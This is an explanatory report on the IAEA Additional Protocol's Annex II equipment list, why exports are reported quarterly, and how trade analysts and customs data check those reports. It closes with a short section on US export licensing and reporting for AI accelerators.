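Annex II is largely a copy of the Trigger List, the NSG's list of goods that its members export only under safeguards. Goodman and Stern trace Annex II to the April 1994 version of that list. The NSG has kept revising the list since then, and in 2019 published the fourteenth revision of the guidelines that contain it. By 2023, Annex II had not changed, and no state had formally proposed an amendment.

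Newer equipment is still subject to export controls, because suppliers decide on licenses using their current lists. Annex II only determines which exports governments must report to the IAEA. A government may therefore examine an export in detail, approve it under the latest Trigger List, and have no duty to report it to the IAEA.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organization, studied 38 technologies that the annexes do not fully cover. Mayhew presents 12 of them, nine of which concern Annex II. One is the electrorefiner, which uses an electric current to separate the elements in used fuel. The reprocessing section of Annex II mainly covers equipment for an older, solvent-based method. Another is equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the feed for electromagnetic enrichment, a method Iraq pursued before 1991. Annex II lists the separators, their magnets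 and their power supplies, but not the systems that produce the feed.

Other entries have become harder to apply. The one for coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997. An exporter who follows the old wording might leave out a pump that the current standard covers, or report one that it no longer covers. Mayhew also suggests that reports on some items may no longer help the IAEA. Nuclear-grade graphite, for example, is much easier to obtain than it was in the 1990s.

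These examples show that the list is out of date, but they don't show how much the IAEA has missed as a result. Goodman and Stern suggest asking governments with experience of nuclear export controls whether the old list leaves significant gaps and whether the current Trigger List would fill them. Without their answers, it is hard to say whether updating the list would reveal important new trade or mostly add paperwork.

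### Changing the annexes

The negotiators expected the lists to need regular revision, and Article 16.b makes them easier to amend than the rest of the protocol. The Board first sets up an "open-ended" working group, meaning that any IAEA member state may send an expert, even if it is not on the Board. The group would normally decide by consensus, and its report has no legal force. Any changes the Board then adopts take effect four months later in all protocols based on the model, and states do not have to ratify them.

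The procedure was a compromise. Some governments wanted the General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, to approve each change, and others wanted to require the agreement of every state with a protocol. Opponents feared that either rule would make amendments too slow. Belgium proposed the expert group so that states outside the Board could take part without a veto over the Board's decision.

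Supporters of an update argue that the gap will widen as companies develop small reactors and new kinds of fuel. Goodman and Stern point to growing interest in an update at the IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium. Two papers there proposed that IAEA staff explain the effects of the changes so that governments could judge the benefits. Changes to Annex II might also require changes to Annex I, since 14 of the 15 activities in Annex I involve making goods that Annex II describes.

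Governments have several reasons to hesitate over updating Annex II. It has not been amended in more than 25 years, so a procedure meant to be routine now looks like a major step. Many IAEA members do not belong to the NSG and may see an update as a way for NSG members to impose their list on everyone else. Mayhew replies that Annex II has been legally independent of the Trigger List since 1997, and that the experts could add items missing from the Trigger List or omit items on it. Some governments may also mistake the annex for a control list and fear new restrictions on their trade, although it does not regulate exports.

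Mayhew also warns against repeating the experience of Committee 25, a Board committee that tried to strengthen safeguards further between 2005 and 2007. It failed partly because governments treated it as a political exercise from the start. An expert group could have the same problem if its recommendations surprised the Board, whose members would need approval from their capitals before voting for them. Opening the lists could also revive the old argument about tritium and other dual-use goods.

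Goodman and Stern propose a less direct route through the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, a 1993 arrangement under which states choose to report nuclear exports and imports to the IAEA. The scheme has its own list of equipment, which the Board can amend without an expert group. The Board did so in 1994 and 1996, before mandatory reports under the protocol largely replaced the scheme. By 2022, 35 states and the EU had committed to take part, but few had sent reports. If the Board updated this list, willing governments could begin reporting newer equipment while others considered whether to amend Annex II.

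This approach has a precedent. In 1992 some governments resisted a universal duty to report nuclear exports. Others began reporting voluntarily, and the protocol later made the reports mandatory for the states that accepted it. A voluntary scheme covers only the states that choose to join, as Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said of the original scheme in 1997. This weakness matters less for exports than it would for declarations of factories or research, because the reports come from suppliers, many of which already license their exports under the current Trigger List and would have most of the information on file.

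## Why are exports reported quarterly and sites only once a year?

The quarterly interval probably comes from a separate system of trade reports that IAEA staff proposed in 1992, five years before the protocol. The annual interval for most other information was meant to limit the work the protocol would create for governments. Both explanations are inferences from successive drafts, remarks during the negotiations, and the reporting duties states already had.

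Three other explanations have weaker support. The strongest of them is that an export happens on a particular day, while a site changes slowly. The next is that an early report lets the IAEA question the importing state before anyone installs the equipment. The weakest is that licensing offices already hold export data. Each may have made quarterly reports easier to accept, but there is evidence against each being the reason for the interval.

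### How the deadlines changed

The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, wrote the first drafts. According to the IAEA, the Board discussed one of them in March 1996, and the Secretariat then consulted governments again and prepared a formal text for the Board's June meeting. Committee 24, which was open to governments, negotiated the protocol from that text between July 1996 and April 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, attributes the short negotiation to this relatively complete draft.

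The draft, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, set an annual deadline for exports too. The table compares it with the final text.

| Information | Draft of May 1996 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, research, factories, mines, stocks and plans | By 31 March each year | By 15 May each year |
| Trade in less pure uranium and thorium for non-nuclear purposes | By 31 March each year | By 15 May each year |
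| Exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material | By 31 March each year | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter |
| Imports of the same goods | By 31 March each year, "where available" | Within 60 days of an IAEA request |
| Moving certain waste | 180 days before | By 15 May each year |
| Further processing of that waste | 180 days before | 180 days before |

Exports are the only item for which the final text requires more frequent routine reports than the draft. Elsewhere, governments mostly gave themselves more time. They gained 45 days for annual updates and no longer had to announce waste movements six months ahead. Under the draft, a state could have waited up to 454 days to report an export made on 1 January, and the average delay would have been 272 days. Under the final text, the average is about 105 days.

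The change came between May 1996 and April 1997, when the committee sent its text to the Board. In their account of the export debate, Rosenthal and colleagues describe arguments over whether to report licenses or shipments, whether to report imports, which goods to list and how to amend the list, but they give no reason for the quarterly interval. They discuss the deadlines in a separate volume that reviews the protocol article by article, so a delegation may have given a reason that this account leaves out.

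The Arms Control Law blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) praises their work for reporting what many delegations said, whereas some negotiating histories give only one party's opinion. The blogger had read only part of the work.

### A formula from 1992

In May 1992 the Secretariat proposed that all states report trade in nuclear equipment and certain materials within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Article 3.d of the protocol sets the same deadline for exports. The proposal led to the Voluntary Reporting Scheme. In October 1996, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat told Committee 24 that it wanted to make the scheme a legal obligation.

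The committee also took its list of goods from the scheme. Germany urged the others to accept the list as it stood, without detailed discussion, and Austria wanted only to remove the word "voluntary". The chairman proceeded on that basis. The committee could easily have taken the deadline from the scheme too. The main exporters also had less reason to object, since by February 1993 most of the major supplier states had told the IAEA that they would provide significant parts of the information.

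The Secretariat's draft of May 1996 is the main difficulty for this explanation. It identified the goods by citing the Board document that set up the voluntary scheme, but it required reports only once a year, so someone must have added the quarterly interval later. It is also unclear whether the scheme itself kept the deadline proposed in 1992, because Rosenthal and colleagues mention no interval in their account of the Board's 1993 decision to set up the scheme.

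This is the only one of these explanations that accounts for both the quarter and the 60 days, and it relies on a document that many of the same governments had discussed a few years earlier. The match could still be a coincidence, because governments compile many statistics by quarter and the protocol also gives an importing state 60 days to confirm a shipment.

### The cost of reporting

With its 1996 draft, the Secretariat included an outline explaining each item of information. The outline promised not to burden states with "excessive or irrelevant requests" and described the declaration as a reasonable balance between the benefits of more information and the costs of regularly providing and using it. Those costs would fall partly on the IAEA, whose staff would have to read whatever states sent.

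The US government described the protocol in similar terms when it sought the Senate's approval. In a letter published with *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that the protocol was designed to balance more effective safeguards against the need to avoid undue interference with legitimate nuclear work. He noted that the declarations were general. Since the IAEA is not allowed to verify them systematically, it has less need for a new set every few months.

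Some governments were reluctant to give even annual figures for their factories. The draft asked for each factory's annual production and approximate capacity. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Brazil considered these figures sensitive, and that Belgium expected companies to resist releasing actual output for commercial reasons. The United States wanted the IAEA to be able to spot a large gap between capacity and output, which might point to undeclared activities. Germany replied that rough estimates would be enough. The committee settled on a description of the "scale of operations" but did not agree on what that meant, except that the data did not have to be precise. Governments that objected to reporting these figures annually would hardly have wanted to report them quarterly.

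More frequent site declarations would also have meant much more paperwork. A state with five nuclear sites normally sends 12 documents in its initial declaration, and would send 48 a year if it had to update them all quarterly. Moving export reports from annual to quarterly would add only three documents a year.

The burden of reporting is the best-documented reason for keeping most of the declaration annual, but it does not explain why exports are reported quarterly. The Secretariat's draft required only one export report a year, so a government concerned only about paperwork would have preferred it.

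### Events and descriptions

The Secretariat's outline comes closest to explaining an interval. In it, the Secretariat expected annual updates because almost all the information was subject to change. States would update some items, such as additional information on how a plant was operating, more often by arrangement with the IAEA. So the Secretariat was considering how quickly information goes out of date, at least for part of the declaration.

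By that reasoning, exports should be reported more often than sites. A site declaration describes something that continues to exist, so if states updated these declarations every quarter, many would write "No Change" most of the time. An export report lists only the shipments made that quarter, so the IAEA cannot learn about April's shipments from a report on January's.

Exports happen on particular dates, but that only partly explains why they are reported quarterly. A country with no nuclear industry may have nothing to export for decades, and it still has to report every quarter. Moving a container of waste also happens on a particular date, yet the committee replaced advance notice of such moves with an annual report.

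Exports of less pure uranium and thorium are a better test, because the draft put them in the same sentence as equipment exports and gave both the same deadline. The committee then moved equipment to a quarterly schedule and left the uranium and thorium on an annual one. A state that ships 34 metric tons of reactor graphite therefore reports it after the end of the quarter, but if it ships 34 tons of uranium concentrate to a foreign paint company, it can wait until the following May. Both shipments cross a border on a known date, so that alone does not explain why equipment exports are reported quarterly.

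This material may be on the annual schedule for several reasons. The sales are for non-nuclear purposes, which makes them less urgent than sales of reactor parts. The importing state also has to report large purchases each year without being asked. And the reporting limits for uranium and thorium apply to yearly totals, which a state knows for certain only when the year is over. This last reason cannot be decisive, because graphite is reported quarterly even though its limit also covers 12 months.

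Governments may also have worried that frequent reports on this material would grow into full accounting, which comprehensive safeguards agreements do not require for it. Rosenthal and colleagues reprint the Secretariat's assurance that the new reports would not require states to measure the material, take physical inventories or report each change in stock. An annual summary with approximate quantities was easy to reconcile with that assurance, somewhat easier than a quarterly one would have been.

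The test supports the explanation based on the 1992 proposal, which covered equipment and non-nuclear material but not uranium or thorium. Under the final protocol, exports of equipment and non-nuclear material are reported quarterly, while exports of uranium and thorium are reported annually. The voluntary scheme included nuclear material by 1993, so the 1992 proposal is again the closer match.

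### Questions to the importing state

Under the draft of May 1996, states would have reported imports each year where they had the data, which would have given the IAEA some information from both sides of a sale. In January 1997 Germany, the United States and seven other countries supported a different arrangement, in which the exporter would report and the importer would confirm the details only if the IAEA asked.

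This made the timing of export reports more important, since the IAEA has nothing to ask about until it hears from the exporter. If exports had stayed on the annual schedule, with its new deadline of 15 May, the IAEA might have had to wait 16 months before asking about a shipment made in January. Quarterly reporting cuts the wait to about five months. The committee may have accepted faster reports from exporters in return for fewer from importers, but there is no direct evidence of this.

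The Secretariat wanted to find problems early. In 1993 it began work that included analyzing export data to identify "at an early stage" any inconsistency between a state's nuclear activities and its declarations. Powell's letter also describes the greater risk of early detection as a deterrent to states considering a secret program.

But the quarterly interval was proposed before the procedure for confirming deliveries, so it probably did not originate with that procedure. The Secretariat proposed quarterly reports in May 1992, when it still expected importers to report everything as well and would not have needed to question them. Rosenthal and colleagues show that the European Community suggested confirming deliveries in response to this proposal.

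Quarterly reports are also poorly suited to catching equipment before it is installed, because they arrive after the goods have left, often by several months. By then a large pressure vessel might still be uninstalled, but a workshop could already have assembled a shipment of rotor tubes into centrifuges. Reporting export licenses would have given more warning, because governments approve licenses before the goods leave. The draft would have had states report these approvals, with expected export dates where available, but the committee replaced them with actual exports. Under the final text, a state may still give an expected date "as appropriate", so it can report early but doesn't have to.

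### Data the licensing office already has

Governments that control nuclear exports keep a file on each application, recording the buyer, the goods and usually the intended use. Nobody has a similar file on every building at a research center or every private laboratory. If the negotiators wanted frequent reports only where governments already had the data, exports were the obvious choice.

The records available to states did influence what they have to report. In 1992 the European Community pointed out that many countries did not license imports of nuclear equipment, and it proposed basing the system on export licenses. The Secretariat's drafts followed that approach, requiring information on license approvals and asking for actual exports and imports only where the state had those figures. In the final text, states have to report imports only on request, and private research only as far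 as they can find out about it with reasonable effort.

But convenience cannot explain why the final text required reports four times as often as the draft, with data that was harder to collect. China objected in October 1996 that an approved license does not mean that an export took place, and the Secretariat later agreed that information on actual exports was more useful. The committee then required states to report actual exports, which a licensing office may learn about only from the company.

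Uranium mines are a second counterexample. The Secretariat told governments that it wanted the same mine data they already supplied for a survey of uranium resources and production, which the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes every two years. Few items in the declaration were easier to provide, yet mines are still reported only once a year.

### Faster duties for nuclear material

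Comprehensive safeguards agreements already required faster reporting of uranium and plutonium. Under them, a state reports changes in its nuclear material monthly and notifies the IAEA before a large transfer leaves the country. It also provides design information on a new plant as early as possible, well before the plant starts operating.

These deadlines depend partly on how the IAEA uses the information. The monthly reports update an account of the material at each plant. Each plant has one or more areas with their own balance, and the reported receipts and shipments have to agree with the material that inspectors find there. If the reports came once a year, inspectors visiting in the autumn would have no current figure to check. Notice of a transfer lets inspectors measure and seal the material before it leaves. Early design information lets the IAEA decide where it will need cameras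 and measuring points while the plant is still easy to change. The protocol requires 180 days' notice of waste processing for a similar reason.

The IAEA adds the quarterly export report to its other information on the exporting and importing countries, and may follow up with a question. A report after the fact is good enough for this, though a year-old report would be less useful. The IAEA doesn't need notice before a reactor pump is shipped, because it keeps no balance of pumps and has no routine inspection to carry out before shipment.

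The importance of the goods explains some of the differences in frequency. A state reports changes in its plutonium monthly, exports of centrifuge parts quarterly, and sales of uranium for paint once a year. But importance cannot explain why a state reports rotor tubes quarterly when a company sells them abroad, but lists a factory that makes the same tubes for domestic use only in its annual declaration. It also does little to explain why states declare enrichment research only once a year. The Secretariat told the committee that a country could bring centrifuges to a very advanced stage before any nuclear material was involved, which makes this research one of the most valuable early signs of a secret program.

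Mobility explains why rotor tubes are reported quarterly only when they are exported, since an exported tube leaves the country while the others stay with a manufacturer the IAEA knows about. But if mobility were the only reason, uranium for paint, and perhaps waste, would be reported quarterly too.

Importance and mobility together fit the final text better than either does alone. The protocol requires quarterly reports on exports of goods made for nuclear use. Export matters because a centrifuge part sent abroad may never appear in another routine report, while a domestic factory will appear again in next year's declaration.

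## What does the IAEA do with the reports, and what have they shown?

The IAEA uses the reports in state evaluation, its continuing comparison of everything it knows about a state's nuclear program. Analysts check exports against the importing state's declarations, trade records and the apparent needs of its program, and ask questions where these disagree. Officials who know the work say these checks have helped find anomalies. But there appears to be no published case of a quarterly export report exposing an undeclared activity, and no public count of the errors and omissions the checks have uncovered.

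### One export, step by step

Ruritania shipped four coolant pumps to Eastlake Power Station in Smalitania on 12 May 2026, and its report reaches the IAEA in August. A trade analyst begins by collecting other information about the two countries. In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead lists the usual sources: state declarations, records of the IAEA's own technical assistance, industry websites and trade databases. Goodman and Stern explain that staff review each source separately and then compare them, allowing for how reliable and detailed each one is.

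The analyst first compares the entry with Smalitania's declarations. Eastlake should appear in them as a nuclear site, and the design information for its reactor should be consistent with pumps of this kind. The analyst then considers whether the reactor needs the pumps. If it has three pumps and Smalitania replaced all of them last year, four more are hard to explain as spares.

Trade records provide a further check. Suppose they show six large pumps going from Ruritania to Smalitania that May, two more than the export report lists. The extra two may be ordinary industrial pumps under the same customs code, or reactor pumps that the exporter failed to report.

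If several reliable sources point to a gap, the IAEA officer responsible for Ruritania can send the state one of two letters. The officer can use a letter under Article 2.c to ask the state to amplify or clarify its declaration, for example by explaining what the other two pumps were. The officer can use a letter under Article 4.d to ask the state to help resolve a question or inconsistency, and may include a request for complementary access.

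The IAEA can also ask Smalitania to confirm the import. If it asks on 1 October, Smalitania has until 30 November to answer, more than six months after the pumps left Ruritania. If Smalitania confirms that four pumps arrived and Ruritania produces customs papers for two ordinary ones, the matter probably ends there. If not, inspectors can use complementary access to check the pumps' serial numbers at Eastlake.

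### What customs data can add

Exporters and importers describe their goods to customs offices for reasons unrelated to safeguards, so a shipment missing from a quarterly report may still appear in customs data. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has helped the IAEA find and assess such data since 2007.

Some databases list individual transactions, often with the quantity, value, date and company names. Others give only monthly or yearly totals. Both kinds use the Harmonized System, an international classification with about 5,000 groups of goods, and a group that includes a nuclear item may also include many ordinary products.

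Versino, Cojazzi and Contini show in *Understanding nuclear trade* how price can narrow the search. Their example is the pressure transducer, which can measure gas pressure in a centrifuge plant but is also used in chemical and semiconductor factories. Customs data groups the models that need an export license with ordinary pressure gauges. The models that need a license cost about $1,000 each, so the researchers took two years of monthly exports to one unnamed country and kept the entries with an average price between $800 and $1,200.

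The remaining entries could be controlled transducers or other instruments with the same price, so the filter gives the IAEA a reason to ask about the goods but doesn't identify them. Pressure transducers are also dual-use goods outside Annex II, so states would not have listed them in quarterly reports. Customs data is useful here because it covers goods that states have no duty to report.

Rare goods are harder to find in the totals. The EU and several other countries keep trade figures confidential if they would identify a single company or shipment, and a sale of four reactor pumps in one month could easily do so. Transaction databases avoid this problem only for countries that release transaction records. When the JRC surveyed these databases, the American, British and Spanish data covered imports but not exports.

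The JRC's newest tool is the Nuclear Trade Atlas, which Versino, Heine and colleagues (2026) describe in *Commodity and country-based views*. It shows world trade under customs codes associated with nuclear goods, though these codes also cover non-nuclear items. The data come from a French research institute, which reconciles the figures when exporting and importing countries report different ones. Reconciled figures are better for measuring total trade, but an analyst looking for an unreported shipment may be more interested in the original discrepancies.

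### Matching shipments of uranium and plutonium

The IAEA has a stricter procedure for nuclear material, called transit matching. For most trade in this material, the shipping and receiving states both routinely report each transfer, and the IAEA tries to match the two reports.

If Ruritania exports reactor fuel, it may have to notify the IAEA at least two weeks before packing it. This applies to shipments of more than one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium or 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent equals one effective kilogram.

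After the transfer, Ruritania reports a decrease in its stock and Smalitania reports an increase. Software can pair the two entries if the batch names and amounts agree. If Smalitania combines two batches into one, IAEA staff have to work out by hand which shipments the combined batch contains, so the IAEA asks states to avoid combining batches.

The IAEA regularly sends each state a list of unmatched transfers, including shipments that no receiving state has reported and receipts that no shipping state has reported. The list leaves out small transactions, such as those of up to 16 grams of plutonium or 20 kg of natural uranium. For low-enriched uranium, the limit is 150 grams of fissile content, or 3.75 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment. States must still report these small transactions in their accounts.

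Many mismatches probably have ordinary causes. For example, the exporting state may have treated a shipment of uranium concentrate as too impure for full accounting, while the importing state entered it as natural uranium under full safeguards. The receipt then has no matching shipment in the exporter's accounts. To resolve a mismatch, the state's nuclear authority can check its database, talk to the plant's accountants and send the IAEA copies of the records. The IAEA prefers an answer before it sends the next list.

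This system once left out nuclear-weapon states, because they have no comprehensive safeguards agreements. In 1974, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union promised to report their exports of nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states, and their imports of material that had been under safeguards in those states. France made a similar promise in 1984, and China in 1991. All five later accepted these duties in legally binding agreements.

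Goodman and Stern write that IAEA analysts also cross-check exports and imports of Annex II goods. But unless the IAEA asks Smalitania about the four pumps, it has no second record to compare with the first.

### Why equipment has no running balance

The IAEA uses transit matching alongside a balance of nuclear material at each plant. It cannot keep a similar balance for Annex II equipment because it lacks several of the quantities needed to calculate one.

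| Part of the balance | Uranium and plutonium under full safeguards | Annex II equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Initial report of all material | No list |
| Imports | Routine reports | Confirmation on request |
| Production | Routine reports | Approximate scale, and only for Annex I factories |
| Transfers within the country | Routine reports | No report |
| Exports | Routine reports | Quarterly reports |
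| Disposal or loss | Routine reports | No report |
| Closing stock | Inventory that inspectors check | No inventory |

Suppose other states report exporting 500 centrifuge rotor tubes to Smalitania over five years. The IAEA would know about those exports, but not how many tubes Smalitania already had, how many broke, or how many its own workshops made. Smalitania's declaration of its workshops would give their approximate output, which is too imprecise to count its tubes.

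The gap is smaller at declared nuclear plants, where the state provides design information that inspectors can verify. Inspectors are unlikely to overlook a reactor's main pumps. Equipment in storage or in an undeclared workshop is the greater problem.

In a restricted note of August 2006, the IAEA Secretariat acknowledged that it had "no routine mechanism" for learning the location, use or status of sensitive equipment that a state had made itself or removed from a closed plant (quoted in Goldschmidt 2008, *IAEA Safeguards*). It therefore could not give assurances that nobody was using such equipment in undeclared activities.

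Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed extra duties for a state that had broken its safeguards agreement and was not fully cooperating. The state would report the Annex II goods it had imported since the year it joined the NPT, those it had made itself, and what had happened to sensitive equipment from closed plants. Inspectors could visit the places where it stored or disposed of that equipment. With these reports, the IAEA could try to draw up a rough balance of such goods, but only for a state already under suspicion.

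The Secretariat's 1992 proposal for universal reporting included inventories of nuclear material, but for equipment it included only trade, so it would not have provided a full balance for every state either.

### Reading the annual and quarterly reports together

Quarterly reports show what equipment is moving between countries. The IAEA learns from the annual updates what each country can make, which buildings it could use, what its researchers are studying and what it plans to build. An export that looks strange on its own may make sense when compared with a ten-year plan for a new reactor.

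Factories are the most direct link between the declarations and the export reports. Mayhew calls the activities in Annex I "key chokepoints" in the fuel cycle. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2023 panel, which noted that comparing the factory declarations with export reports and other information may reveal a state buying or making more than its declared program needs.

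In an invented example, a country declares that its factory made 60 metric tons of zirconium tubes in 2025. Its four quarterly reports list a total of 40 tons of exports, and its reactors need about 15 tons. The remaining 5 tons could be stock or the result of rounding. If the exports had come to only 10 tons, 35 tons would need explaining. They might be stock, small exports below the reporting limit, or something else. The IAEA could start this comparison once the annual update arrived, by 15 May 2026. By then it would have had all four export reports for at least ten weeks.

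The IAEA can also check what states declare about buildings against satellite images. It asks states to describe every feature of a nuclear site that is visible in a satellite image, as well as underground structures. It prefers maps in a digital format that its mapping software can read. If an image shows a new hall that the site declaration leaves out, and a quarterly report lists equipment for the same site, the analyst has related questions for the state about the hall and the equipment.

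The export reports do not cover transfers of technical knowledge, but research declarations can partly fill this gap. The IAEA asks states to say which other countries take part in each project and what they contribute. JRC researchers have tried to supplement these declarations with scientific publications. *Supporting the additional protocol* (2021), cited by Sevini and colleagues, used such publications to examine international collaboration on Annex I activities. Joint papers can show that two laboratories work together when neither country mentions it, though they cannot prove that anyone transferred a sensitive design.

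The two sets of reports help the IAEA even when they contain no anomaly. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium by each possible route. A country that makes its own rotor tubes could finish a centrifuge plant sooner than one that has to find a foreign supplier. Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) write in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* that information on trade and industry directly affects these estimates, which in turn affect the type, intensity and frequency of safeguards work in the country.

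Customs statistics can indicate some of a country's nuclear-related industrial capabilities. *The use of trade statistics to map States’ nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Versino, Marinova and colleagues, 2018) tried an index of comparative advantage, which economists calculate by dividing a product's share of a country's exports by its share of world exports. If a type of metal tube makes up 0.4 percent of a country's exports and 0.1 percent of the world's, the index is 4, which suggests an established industry. The results were preliminary, and the index cannot detect a factory that sells only at home.

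### Exports to states without a protocol

A state with an Additional Protocol must report an export whether or not the buyer's state has one. If a German company sells equipment for a reactor in Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol, Germany must still report the sale. The IAEA then learns something about Brazil's program that no protocol requires Brazil to declare. Goodman and Stern consider this one of the main benefits of export reports, along with information about states that have small quantities protocols.

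The IAEA has fewer ways to follow up when the importing state has no additional protocol. It cannot require that state to confirm the import, or use complementary access to visit the address in the exporter's report. It can still ask questions and use its other rights under the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement, such as verifying the design of a declared plant. An export report may also show that the state is building a reactor or fuel plant and should already have provided the facility's design information.

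When a state brings its protocol into force, the IAEA can also compare the state's initial declaration with years of earlier export reports from its suppliers. For example, a research center that received a machine for chopping up irradiated fuel in 2018 should be able to explain it if the state makes its initial declaration in 2026.

### Cases and numbers

Goodman and Stern make the strongest general claim for the checks, writing that comparing exports and imports has been "useful in detecting anomalies" and directing investigations. They add that the IAEA has occasionally used trade and procurement data to establish when an activity started or stopped, and that some of these timelines contradicted other information it had received. They do not name the states or say how often this happened. It is also unclear how much the quarterly reports contributed, because the timelines draw on other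 trade data too.

Figures on how much trade analysis the IAEA does are easier to find. *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018) reports that IAEA analysts supplied about 90 trade reports to state evaluation groups in 2017. This shows that trade analysis had become routine, but the count doesn't separate reports that uncovered a hidden purchase from those that found nothing unusual. The voluntary scheme adds little evidence because so few of its participants send reports.

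Most published cases involve information that the IAEA did not get from export reports. In 1998 Iran signed a contract with a Russian supplier for laser equipment for an undeclared enrichment plant at Lashkar Ab'ad. The supplier never delivered all of the equipment, but IAEA experts later concluded that the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium. Goldschmidt uses the case to argue that both exporters and importers should report Annex II transfers systematically. Routine reports might have revealed the contract, but none did, as neither country had a protocol in force in 1998.

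Libya is a similar case. Its secret weapons program, which relied on an international procurement network, became public in December 2003. Tarvainen writes in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that the IAEA had already noticed weak signs of undeclared work but did not know whether they mattered. In November 2004 the IAEA set up a nuclear trade analysis unit, which Tarvainen later led. Libya was one reason for starting this kind of analysis, so the case is not evidence that the analysis works.

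South Korea is a clearer example of a declaration revealing an omission, though the omission did not involve exports. In August 2004, in connection with its first declarations under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. Its safeguards agreement required it to report the experiments earlier.

Researchers outside the IAEA have also used public trade records successfully. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that the nuclear procurement networks of Pakistan and India were larger and more visible in public information than earlier work had documented. This supports the use of trade data, but Pakistan has no Additional Protocol and India's is limited, so the finding is weak evidence about whether such data can correct the declarations of a state with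 an ordinary protocol.

Governments report other benefits. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed Euratom and 20 states with protocols, whose nuclear industries ranged from large to almost nonexistent. Participants said that the benefits outweighed the extra work, and mentioned better export and import controls and closer cooperation between government agencies. Almost all of them also reported fewer IAEA inspections and visits. These are the participants' own accounts, and the survey did not measure whether the IAEA had become better at finding undeclared activities.

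The lack of published cases is weak evidence that the reports have failed. The IAEA treats much of its work with states as confidential, so a corrected omission may never become public. The reports may also deter states from buying equipment through legal channels, which no list of discrepancies could show. But without a count of inquiries and their results, outsiders cannot tell whether the IAEA regularly finds omissions through the quarterly reports or mostly confirms what it already knew.

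### What the reports can miss

An exporting state without an Additional Protocol does not have to send quarterly reports. If the importing state has no protocol either, the IAEA may have only customs data and information from other governments.

States with an Additional Protocol also leave items out of their reports. Sevini and colleagues give the example of parts of larger plants, which are left out because companies or officials sometimes assume that only major equipment counts. A component may also go unreported because it is for a laboratory or pilot project rather than a full-scale plant. These omissions are a problem because a secret program may begin in a laboratory and buy parts one at a time. Annex II is also old, which makes the problem worse.

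A state can also make equipment in a hidden factory at home, using imported dual-use machines that the quarterly reports do not cover. The IAEA looks into trade in some dual-use goods with large civilian markets, including lasers, mass spectrometers and carbon fiber, but Mead notes that it does so case by case.

Smugglers pose a different problem, because they can describe the goods falsely or name a buyer who will send them on to another country. Tarvainen points to free-trade zones, where controls may be so light that the government does not know what passes through. A government that is part of the scheme will not report the sale.

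Some of the most useful warnings come from sales that never take place. If a company turns down a suspicious order, or a government refuses a license, there is no export to report. NSG members tell one another about refused licenses. In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments for this information, along with details of suspicious orders that companies had not filled. By the end of 2007 it had approached about 20 states, and several were providing information voluntarily, but in 2009 it was not receiving information about refused licenses regularly.

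## Who reports accelerator shipments and data centers today, and what has been proposed?

No international body collects reports on AI accelerators. The nearest equivalents are national or European. The United States gathers data on many shipments through export licenses and customs filings, and since November 2026 it has required monthly reports on some sales to five countries. The European Union requires larger data centers to report by 15 May each year, the same date as the protocol's annual updates, but the reports cover energy, not accelerators. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose the graphics processors they import. Researchers have proposed international registers of chips and data centers, and at least one draft treaty has separate rules for holdings and transfers.

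### What licenses and customs filings record

US export controls cover accelerators above certain performance levels. Whether a sale needs a license depends on the chip, the destination and the customer. The license application lists the buyer, the final recipient, the intended use, and the quantity and value of the goods. But a license shows only what a company may ship, as China pointed out when states negotiated the Additional Protocol.

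Customs filings cover actual shipments. Before the goods leave, the exporter files an electronic record that lists the final recipient, the destination country, the quantity and value, a customs code, and the license number if there is one. The record does not identify individual chips. The customs codes are also broad, and a server with eight accelerators may appear as one computer.

These filings cover only goods that leave the United States, but much AI hardware ships directly to customers from factories in Taiwan and elsewhere. US law still applies to much of it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made accelerator covered by US rules remains covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server. The US government may therefore license a sale but have no customs record of its own showing that the shipment took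 place. Nuclear export reports avoid this problem because the exporting state files them.

### Conditions on sales to China

Until January 2026, the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presumed that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows it to license these sales under certain conditions.

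An applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. BIS uses this total to limit exports to China and Macau. The total processing performance of the chips exported there may not exceed half that of the units of the same chip shipped to US customers. A company that had shipped 200,000 units to US customers could therefore send at most 100,000 to China and Macau.

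The applicant also describes the recipient's physical security and its checks on customers. If the recipient will rent out computing power, the application must list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A US-headquartered laboratory then checks the performance of every shipment, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China and should appear in US customs filings.

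All of this information is due with the application or before export. The rule does not require a regular report on where the chips are after they reach China, though BIS can attach further conditions to an individual license. BIS predicted that the rule would add about 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total.

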